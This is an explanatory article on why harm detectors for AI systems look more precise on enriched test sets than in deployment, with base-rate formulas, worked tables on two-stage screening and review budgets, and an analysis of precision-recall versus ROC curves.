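# Why precision measured on enriched test sets overstates deployment performance, and how to report harm detectors at realistic base rates

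## Harm detectors, their error rates and enriched test sets

A harm detector is a program that examines something an AI system has read, written or done, and flags it if it looks harmful. Each case it examines may be a single message, a whole conversation or the log of a run by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools). Companies use detectors to find people misusing a chatbot, agents that an attacker has hijacked, users in a mental-health crisis and models that misbehave. Such cases are rare in ordinary use, but test sets often hold about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, depends on this mix and is one of the most quoted test results.

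### From a case to a flag

The simplest detectors are fixed rules, such as a list of the tools an agent may call. Others are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless. A linear probe is a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway while it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange between user and model, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines the suspicious ones. Google has also added probes to its live Gemini deployments, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

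A language model with written instructions can also act as the detector, and is then usually called a judge or a monitor. OpenAI runs one on its own coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor reviews the tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning after each session ends, and passes suspicious sessions to human reviewers.

Most of these methods give each case a score, then use the score to decide whether to flag it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write the rule as f(x) ≥ θ, where f(x) is the score of case x and θ is the threshold for flagging it. The threshold can be chosen with different aims. Abbasi and colleagues mainly use the score that 80% of the attacks in their training data reach, which fixes roughly how much harm the detector catches. Cunningham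 and colleagues set a threshold at which their classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which fixes how often the detector flags ordinary chats.

A detector with a good risk score can still miss harm if its threshold is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and similar harms, in a study commissioned by the software firm ImproveIT Solutions. The service returns a risk score and a recommended action, and Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only when the service recommended acting on it. In the English test on gambling harm, the risk score separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, so a better threshold would have caught every harmful case, but the action rule missed 14.4% of them.

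Some detectors output no score to adjust. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compares four detectors of psychological risk in chatbot conversations. Two of them, a linear model and a small neural network, output continuous scores. The other two, a language-model judge and a cascade that avoids 73% of the calls to the judge, output only yes or no.

A detector's measured error rates also depend on how harm is defined. Tuzhykov counts a message as harmful if a moderator on a consumer or youth platform should receive an alert about it. A message from a victim whose ordeal is ongoing therefore counts as harmful, while a message about an incident that is over counts as harmless. Because other platforms may define harm differently, Tuzhykov reports the victims' messages as a separate group.

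### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a test set has 1,000 conversations, 500 harmful and 500 harmless, and a detector at a fixed threshold flags 450 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Each conversation falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the detector flagged it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 true positives | 50 false negatives | 500 |
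| Harmless | 10 false positives | 490 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a harmful conversation that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the detector flags, and a true negative is one that it does not flag.

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that are harmful. It is usually written as π, and in this test set it is 500/1,000, or 50%.

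Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 450/500, or 90%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and it is also known as the true-positive rate (TPR).

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, which here is 10/500, or 2%. Medical papers tend to report the complement, specificity, which here is 98%.

Precision, as above, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 450/460, or 97.8%. In medicine it is the positive predictive value (PPV).

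Two further figures describe the workload a detector creates for reviewers. The alert rate is the share of all cases that it flags, here 460/1,000, or 46%. The number of false alarms per true alarm is 10/450, so a reviewer would see one false alarm for every 45 true alarms.

Papers often summarize these results in a single number. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.94 in the example. Accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is 940/1,000, or 94%. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, point out that if one case in a thousand is positive, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. They cite a review of 517 papers on imbalanced classification, 201 of which still used accuracy.

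### What the two curves plot

The figures in the example apply to one threshold. If the operator lowers it, the detector flags more conversations, both harmful and harmless, so recall and FPR rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this tradeoff in detecting users in distress, where the company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

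The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the tradeoff between recall and FPR. It has one point for each threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The detector in the example gives the point at 2% FPR and 90% recall. A strong detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge because the detector catches most harmful cases while flagging few harmless ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

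The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall, so the example gives the point (90%, 97.8%). Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it (AUPRC), which they often estimate with average precision. Brabec and Machlica recommend this curve when flags go straight to a person with limited time, such as a security analyst or a doctor, because it shows what fraction of the flags are worth reading. The two curves respond differently to a change in prevalence.

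A detector that answers only yes or no produces a single point on each plot instead of a curve. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* therefore reports average precision for its linear model and neural network but not for its judge or cascade.

### Why test sets hold so many harmful cases

An enriched test set deliberately contains a higher proportion of harmful cases than deployment does. Teams build them mainly because random samples contain too few harmful cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 2,000, show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and that about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain no such message about nine times out of ten. To find 500, as many harmful cases as in the example, a team would have to label about 5 million messages. At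 a minute per message, that is roughly forty years of full-time work for one person.

Brabec and Machlica put the ratio the same way: for a condition that affects 1 in 10,000, a test set with the natural mix needs some 10,000 labelled negatives for each positive, which is often out of reach. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general rule for recall. With R for recall and w for the precision that the tester wants in the estimate, the number of labels N that a random sample requires grows as

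N ∝ R(1 − R) / (w²π).

The number of labels needed in a random sample is inversely proportional to π because only harmful cases provide information about recall. When harm becomes ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. With the 500 harmful conversations in the example, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A random sample would need 5 million labels to match that precision.

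The labels are also hard to obtain. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors supported OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations. When several of them judged whether a model's reply was acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that one expert's verdict may not settle a difficult case. *Agile Modeling* (2023) lets users build image classifiers for their own concepts. Only the user can label images for their concept, and the method allows each user fewer than 1,000 test images. Most of the concepts occur in under 0.1% of images, so a random test set of that size would contain fewer than one positive image on average for those concepts.

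Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) proposes "enrichment" sampling for medical records, in which reviewers read more of the records that an easily obtained, related variable marks as likely cases. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, accepts enrichment in its guidance on software that marks suspicious spots in scans. When a disease is very rare, a trial in real clinics may need too many patients, and a collection of old scans with extra diseased cases can be used instead. According to the guidance, enrichment will probably change how the doctors in the study perform.

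Testers of AI systems may keep every real harmful example they have and discard most of the harmless ones, which Brabec and Machlica consider reasonable for training but misleading for testing. They may also have language models write the cases. Tuzhykov's 2,332 cases are all synthetic, with 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless.

The share of harmful samples varies widely between test sets. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples, and no evaluation deliberately tested more than one mix. The share can be even higher in safety test sets for chatbots. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts carry the label "crime". A program that gives every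 text that label and no other scores an F1 of 0.910 on this benchmark, pooled over all categories.

Enrichment often changes the harmless cases as well. Test authors like to include hard negatives, harmless cases chosen or written to resemble harmful ones, because easy cases reveal little about a detector's weak spots. Over half of Tuzhykov's harmless cases share their topic with the harmful ones, for instance a bank's genuine fraud warning. Another 171 are copies of harmful messages with the harmful element edited out. The service flagged 10 of those 171 and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. An FPR therefore applies to harmless cases like those in the test, and a set full of hard negatives may give a higher FPR than ordinary traffic.

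OpenAI builds its tests of ChatGPT's own replies on a similar principle. It picks conversations that are likely to draw out a bad answer and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, an OpenAI safety report from March 2026, also describes a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations modelled on real use. Such tests are good for tracking progress from one model to the next, but they don't show how often a model fails in live use.

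### One class or two

Recall uses only the top row of the table, the 500 harmful conversations, and FPR uses only the row below it. Precision uses the column of flagged conversations, 450 from the first row and 10 from the second, so it depends on how many conversations of each kind the tester included.

If we add 500 more harmless conversations of the same kind, the detector should flag about 10 of them. It then flags about 20 out of 1,000 harmless conversations, so the FPR is still 2%. Recall also stays the same because the harmful conversations have not changed. Precision, however, drops from 97.8% to 450/470, or 95.7%, even though the detector is the same. Statisticians call this a prior shift, in which prevalence changes but the distribution of cases within each class does not.

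Here the tester has only doubled the number of harmless conversations. In live traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, there are 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one. What share of the same detector's flags would be correct on that traffic at the same threshold?

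## How precision falls as harmful cases become rarer

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, precision would fall from 97.8% on the test set to 0.45%, or about one correct flag in 223. The detector would still catch 90% of harmful conversations and flag 2% of harmless ones.

### Counting the flags

Suppose the operator runs the detector on a million conversations, and 1,000 of them (1 in 1,000) are harmful. With a recall of 90%, it flags 900 of those. With an FPR of 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers therefore receive 20,880 conversations, and precision is 900/20,880, or 4.3%.

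The same steps work for any numbers. Among N cases with prevalence π, πN are harmful and (1 − π)N are harmless. The detector flags πN·TPR of the harmful cases and (1 − π)N·FPR of the harmless ones. Dividing the harmful flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive this formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, which here is a flag. Recall and FPR describe the detector, and π describes the traffic. Because N cancels, a busier service has more flags to read but the same precision.

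For the detector in the example, a million conversations give these results:

| Prevalence | Harmful conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% | 222 |

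Once harm is rare, making it rarer reduces the number of true alarms but barely changes the number of false alarms. Nearly all the traffic is already harmless, and 2% of almost a million messages is almost 20,000. If harm became ten times rarer, the total number of flags would fall only from 20,880 to 20,088, so an operator who watched only that total would hardly notice. The last row matches OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector as good as this one would raise about 222 false alarms for every such message it caught.

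Every score calculated from precision also depends on π. The example detector's F1 is 0.94 on the balanced test set and 0.08 at 1 in 1,000. Brabec and colleagues plot precision against prevalence for a hypothetical classifier with a recall of only 60% but an FPR of 0.1%. Its F1 would be 0.75 on a balanced test set, lower than the example detector's. At 1 in 1,000, its precision would be 38% and its F1 would be 0.46, much higher than the example detector's. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit such reversals by choosing a mix of cases that favors their own method.

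### Odds and the false-positive rate

The formula is easier to use when written with odds, the number of harmful cases for each harmless one. Dividing the harmful flags by the harmless flags gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPR / FPR).

The left side is the odds that a flagged case is harmful, and π/(1 − π) is the odds before the detector is run. The ratio TPR/FPR, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. For the example detector it is 0.9/0.02, or 45. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999 before a flag and 45 to 999 after it, which is the 4.3% precision calculated earlier.

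Turned upside down, the same equation gives the reviewers' burden:

false alarms per true alarm = ((1 − π) / π) × (FPR / TPR).

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate produces 999 × 0.02/0.9, or 22.2, false positives for each true positive. Each further tenfold drop in prevalence multiplies this ratio by about ten, for any detector whose recall and false positive rate stay the same.

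When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the FPR, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Raising recall from 90% to its maximum of 100% would only cut the number of false alarms per true alarm from 22.2 to 20. The FPR can keep falling, and each tenfold cut in it reduces that ratio tenfold.

For half the flags to be correct, the two kinds of flag have to balance, which requires

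FPR = (π / (1 − π)) × TPR.

With a recall of 90%, that means an FPR of about 0.09% at 1 in 1,000 and 0.009% at 1 in 10,000. The example detector's FPR of 2% is 22 times too high at the first prevalence and 222 times too high at the second. Brabec and Machlica point out that with one harmful case for every 100 harmless ones, half the flags from a detector with perfect recall and an FPR of 1% are wrong. The 500 harmless conversations in the example's test set are too few to confirm an FPR of 0.09%, because a detector with that rate would flag fewer than one of them on average.

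### Why people expect a higher number

Psychologists studied this mistake well before anyone built detectors for chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a problem adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

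The witness works like a detector of Green cabs with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The odds that the cab was Green start at 15 to 85, and the testimony multiplies them by four to give 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. Across three earlier studies with 147 participants, the median and most common answers were both 80%, the witness's accuracy. People still based their answers on the witness alone when researchers varied the order of the information, the colours, the base rate and the witness's reliability.

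Bar-Hillel collected nearly 3,000 responses to about 45 such problems, mostly from applicants taking the Hebrew University's entrance exams. The results ruled out misreading and an inability to combine two uncertain facts as explanations. People left out the base rate because they thought it had no bearing on the case. In a study by Lyon and Slovic that Bar-Hillel cites, participants read arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both, and half still chose the witness alone. Bar-Hillel's *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980) proposes that people rank information by how specifically it concerns the case and let the most specific item dominate.

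Readers of published test results probably make a similar mistake, treating a precision of 97.8% as a property of the detector and the share of harmful conversations as background. Bar-Hillel notes that the psychologists Meehl and Rosen had warned in 1955 that people who design and use diagnostic tests did the same, judging a test by its hit rate and forgetting how rare the condition was.

### Axelsson's security officer

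In computer security, the argument became widely known through Stefan Axelsson's work on intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. The conference version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), identifies the false alarm rate as the limiting factor, "contrary to what has previously been thought". The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), gives the full calculation.

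Axelsson imagines a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. There are two break-in attempts a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an attack. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of the alarms would be real. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% only reduces that to 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall.

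Axelsson then groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and counts alarms per day. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 yields 100 false alarms a day, and at most two real ones. An officer could in principle investigate them all, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would. No one had studied this experimentally in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

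Most published detectors of the time did badly by this standard. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. A few came close to the target, including the best system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records without a proportional rise in attacks.

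Axelsson acknowledges that the starting figures are assumptions. They do not affect the formula, but the conclusion depends on them and on the choice of unit. The prevalence, recall and FPR in the formula all have to refer to the same unit, so a prevalence per log record can't be used with an FPR per event. Detectors of AI misuse raise the same issue because a case can be a message, a conversation or an agent's whole run. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and the operator flags a conversation whenever any of its messages is flagged, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has a 4.9% chance of being flagged, provided the errors are independent.

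### Working back from a published precision

Many papers report precision and recall but leave out the FPR. If they also state how many harmful and harmless cases the test set held, a reader can recover it by solving the formula for FPR:

FPR = (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × TPR,

where π is now the share of harmful cases in the test set. For the example, the first factor is 1, the second is 10/450 and the third is 0.9, which gives 2%. The reader can then put the recovered FPR into the precision formula with a realistic π.

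The equation appears in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. At most cut-offs, one such score, COMPAS, had about the same precision for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal recall, this difference in prevalence alone would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova concludes that when prevalence differs between groups, a score with equal precision in both cannot also have equal error rates. For the same reason, a harm detector cannot keep both its precision and its error rates unchanged when prevalence drops.

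*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the relation and notes that it holds for any classifier. It does so because it only rearranges the four counts in one table. An assumption is needed only when someone applies the FPR to a different population.

Brabec and Machlica offer a shortcut that works directly from the counts. If p_test is the share of harmful cases in the test set and p_real the share in use, then

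adjusted precision = (a·TP) / (a·TP + b·FP), with a = p_real / p_test and b = (1 − p_real) / (1 − p_test),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The weights a and b turn the test set's mix into the real one. For a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, each harmful conversation in the example counts as 0.002 of a conversation and each harmless one as 1.998. The 450 true positives then weigh 0.9 and the 10 false positives weigh 19.98, which gives 4.3% again.

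Reweighting also removes a reason for building a test set with the natural mix. In 2018 Brabec and Machlica still advised testers to copy the real mix as closely as they could, ideally without resampling. Two years later, both co-wrote the paper that advises against resampling a test set to match it. Brabec and colleagues took an image classifier and a collection in which 1 picture in 1,000 showed an agama, a kind of lizard, and asked how precise the classifier would be if 1 in 100 did. They calculated the answer from the full collection, and also discarded other pictures at random until the mix was right, repeating this 30 times. The 30 reduced sets, each with 5,000 pictures, gave widely scattered precision-recall curves because the discarded pictures carried information about the FPR. For an enriched test set, resampling can be impossible. The example has only 500 harmless conversations,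 so keeping even one harmful conversation would make the rate 1 in 501, which is still above 1 in 1,000.

Neither formula helps much when a test set is almost entirely harmful. Take a set in which 97% of cases are harmful, like the Polish benchmark where that share of texts carries the label "crime". A program that flags everything has a precision of 97% on it. Three detectors with a recall of 90% and very different FPRs would look like this:

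| FPR | Precision when 97% of cases are harmful | Precision when 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.9% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 0.2% |

On a test set where 97% of cases are harmful, a detector with 90% recall has a precision of 98.3% even if it flags half of the harmless cases. Rounding adds further uncertainty. If a paper reports 99% precision and 90% recall on such a set, the false positive rate (FPR) could be anywhere from 15% to 44%, whereas the same figures on a balanced set would put it between 0.5% and 1.4%. The FPR is also hard to measure precisely, because a set of 1,000 cases would contain only 30 harmless ones, and each false alarm would change the FPR by 3.3 percentage points. If every case in a test set is harmful, any detector that flags anything has 100% precision, however often it would flag harmless cases.

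### What has to stay the same

Every projection so far applies the test set's recall and FPR to live traffic. This is valid under prior shift, which requires the distribution of harmful cases to be the same in the test set as in live traffic, and likewise the distribution of harmless cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for this condition, including "label shift" and "target shift". *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) traces the term "prior probability shift" to the statistician Amos Storkey.

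Enrichment alone does not violate the condition. A tester who samples at random from all harmful cases and from all harmless cases can mix the two in any proportion and still measure the rates correctly. The rates can be wrong when testers don't select cases at random within each class. For example, harmful cases found by an older detector or a keyword search may be easier to catch than those nobody found, which would inflate measured recall.

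Including too many hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, causes the opposite error by inflating the measured FPR. Suppose a detector flags 4% of hard negatives and only 0.01% of ordinary chats. If hard negatives make up half of the test's harmless cases, the measured FPR is 2%, as in the running example, and the formula gives a precision of 4.3% at 1 in 1,000. If they make up only 1% of harmless live traffic, the real FPR is 0.05% and precision is 64%, so the test greatly understates precision. A test with no hard negatives would measure an FPR of 0.01% and overstate precision as 90%.

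Abbasi and colleagues found a milder version of this in their detectors of hijacked agents. At one threshold, a logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same threshold, with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

Axelsson had the same doubt about the DARPA evaluation in 2000. The evaluation used simulated harmless traffic, modelled on traffic from a US Air Force base and a research institute. When the evaluators introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, recall fell sharply, but the false alarm rate did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. The test largely lacked unfamiliar harmless behaviour, which occurs constantly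 in live systems.

Experiments that change only the class proportions cannot show whether the cases within each class keep the same distribution. Researchers who study quantification, the task of estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data, usually test their methods on samples drawn from one labelled pool and mixed at prevalences from 0% to 100%, so the distribution within each class stays the same by design. González and colleagues also simulated other kinds of change. Many methods that had worked well under prior shift, where only the class proportions change, did not work well under the other kinds, and no method was robust to all of them.

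Quantification matters to operators for a second reason, which is that the formula requires π, and in live traffic nobody knows it exactly. Counting flags gives a poor estimate. In the example with 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, the detector flags 2.1% of the traffic, which is 21 times the true prevalence. In principle, an operator can correct the count:

π = (alert rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

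With an alert rate of 2.088%, this gives exactly 0.1%. But if the FPR on live traffic is 1.9% and the operator uses the test's 2%, the estimate is negative. When the harm rate is smaller than the uncertainty in the FPR, the operator can learn almost nothing about the amount of harm from the number of flags, and needs human labels for a sample or some other source.

### Two detectors in a row

Operators can reduce false alarms by checking the flags with a second detector before a person reads them. In a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the example detector flags 20,880. Of those flagged conversations, 4.3% are harmful, which is the base rate for the second detector.

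Suppose the second detector also has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and that its errors are independent of the first one's within each class. Among harmless conversations, for instance, it is just as likely to flag one that the first detector flagged as one that it cleared. The second detector then flags 810 of the 900 harmful conversations that the first one flagged, and about 400 of the 19,980 harmless ones. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%. Each detector multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful by 45, so the odds rise from 1 to 999 before any screening to about 2 to 1 after both detectors. Recall falls to 81%, because both detectors now have to flag a harmful conversation. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, the same pair would have a precision of only 17%.

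Independence is a strong assumption, because two classifiers that learned from similar examples will probably misclassify the same conversations, such as a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about lethal doses. If the second detector makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags the same conversations, and precision and recall don't change. Most pairs presumably fall between independence and identical errors. If the second detector kept 95% of the true alarms but also half of the false ones, the reviewers would get 855 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, for a precision of 7.9%.

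In that last case the second detector multiplies the odds by only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5), even if it would multiply them by 45 when working alone. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one on cases that the first detector has already flagged, and a tester can only measure it by running the second detector on those cases. Published recall and FPR for each detector alone are not enough to predict how the pair will perform. Detectors that use different inputs, such as a probe on the model's internal activations and a classifier that reads the text, seem more likely to make different mistakes, but this also needs measuring.

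The second stage can be slow and expensive because it handles only about 2% of the traffic. Having a second stage also lets the operator recover some recall by lowering the first detector's threshold. For example, the first detector might then catch 98% of harmful conversations and flag 10% of harmless ones. If the second detector kept its original rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the pair would have 88% recall and 31% precision, but the second detector would have to examine about 101,000 conversations instead of 21,000. The people who read the final flags are a further stage, and they also make mistakes.

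### When reviewers can read only so much

Operators often start from the number of flags that people can review. Suppose a team can review 500 out of every million conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the example detector flags 20,880 per million at its original threshold. Reviewers who picked 500 of these at random would find about 22 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and the other 978 or so would be either unflagged or flagged but unread.

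It is better to raise the threshold until the detector flags only the 500 conversations with the highest scores. The operator then fixes the alert rate, and recall follows from it:

recall = precision × alert rate / π.

The number of harmful cases caught equals precision times the number of flags, so it cannot exceed the number of flags. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. With an alert rate of 0.05%, the team can read 500 conversations, so recall cannot exceed 50%, even if every flag is correct.

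How close a detector comes to that ceiling depends on its ROC curve. For illustration, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless conversations each follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. The example's one known point, a recall of 90% at an FPR of 2%, then determines the entire curve, and the 500 highest-scoring conversations in a million break down as follows:

| Prevalence | Harmful conversations | Harmful among the 500 flags | Precision | Recall |
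|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 500 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 373 | 75% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 51 | 10% | 51% |

At 1 in 1,000, three out of four flags are now correct, which reviewers would find tolerable, but recall has dropped from 90% to 37%. The top row shows how misleading precision can be when the number of flags is fixed. If a wave of misuse raised the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, precision would rise to almost 100%, while 9,500 harmful conversations would go unread.

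A threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary chats, like the one Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat, limits the workload in much the same way. It produces roughly 1,000 flags per million harmless conversations, plus any harmful ones the detector catches. The operator again gives up recall, which can fall much further than expected when the traffic changes. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on kinds of work missing from the training data, such as banking or medical tasks, and used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset each threshold so that the detector would raise alerts at its old rate. One detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, had caught 68% of attacks on familiar work. On the new kinds of work, after the reset and with attacks in 2% of sessions, it caught between 12% and 27%. Counting alerts would not have revealed this drop, because the reset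 was designed to keep their number the same.

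## What happens to precision-recall and ROC curves

If harmful cases become rarer and nothing else changes, a detector's ROC curve stays where it was and its precision-recall curve sinks.

### One detector at four prevalences

Recall and FPR each depend on only one class, so changing the class mix leaves the ROC curve in place, apart from sampling noise. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the change in the precision-recall curve by holding recall fixed. Each recall corresponds to one threshold and therefore one FPR, so only π changes in the prevalence formula. When π falls, precision falls too, and each point on the precision-recall curve moves straight down.

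The earlier detector has a recall of 90% at an FPR of 2%. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations again follow two equally wide bell curves, a stricter threshold catches 50% of harmful conversations at an FPR of 0.043%, and a looser one catches 98% at an FPR of 10%.

| Prevalence | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 98% recall | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
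| 50% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 91% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 99% | 83% | 52% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 92% | 31% | 9% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 4.3% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

On a balanced set, AUROC and AUPRC are both 0.99. When 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, AUROC is still 0.99 but AUPRC has fallen by almost half. The precision-recall curve also changes shape, because as harmful conversations become rarer, precision falls first at thresholds with a high FPR. When 1 in 10 conversations is harmful, the loose threshold has 52% precision, while the strict one still has 99%.

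Williams checked the formula on artificial data. Williams trained a simple classifier to separate two overlapping clouds of points and measured its precision-recall curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The first curve, rescaled with the formula, closely matched the second. Williams remarks that few people seem to know this prediction is possible.

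### Why areas from different test sets don't compare

A detector that scores cases at random flags the same share of harmful and harmless cases at every threshold, so its precision is about π at any recall. Its AUPRC is therefore also about π, which is 0.5 on a balanced set, 0.09 with ten harmless cases for each harmful one, and 0.001 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. An AUPRC of about 0.5 can come from a useless detector tested on a balanced set or from the strong detector in the table tested on realistic traffic.

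Subtracting the random score, or dividing by it, does not make scores comparable across different mixes of positives and negatives. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried both corrections in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using three simulated classifiers of different quality at 1, 9 and 99 negatives per positive. Neither correction gave a classifier the same score at every mix, because the effect of the mix depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. For the detector in the table, subtraction gives 0.49, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.52 from the top row to the bottom, and division gives about 2, 9.5, 79 and 525.

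The worst possible score also depends on prevalence. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, start from the fact that a detector cannot flag more harmless cases than the test set contains. With 100 harmful and 200 harmless cases, for example, a recall of 60% and a precision of 20% would take 240 false positives, which is impossible. At recall R, precision must be at least

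πR / (1 − π + πR),

so the lower right part of the plot is out of reach for any detector, however bad. The area of this unachievable region is

1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π,

which is 0.31 on a balanced set, 0.05 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.005 at 1%. A detector that ranked every harmless case above every harmful one would still have an AUPRC of 0.31 on a balanced set.

Averaging AUPRC over tasks with different base rates is misleading. Boyd and colleagues look at a film database in which a program has to predict several kinds of fact. About half of the candidate facts about gender are true, but only about 5% of those about genre are. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than chance for gender and reasonably good for genre, yet averaging gives the two scores equal weight. A safety benchmark has the same problem if it averages AUPRC over harm categories with different proportions of harmful examples.

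Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. They tested this on a program that predicts which professor advises which student, trained on equal numbers of true and false pairs. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on a test set with the same balance and 0.330 on the original data, which had 24 false pairs for each true one. After rescaling, the scores were 0.785 and 0.316, so rescaling removed only a small part of the gap.

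### How the two curves correspond

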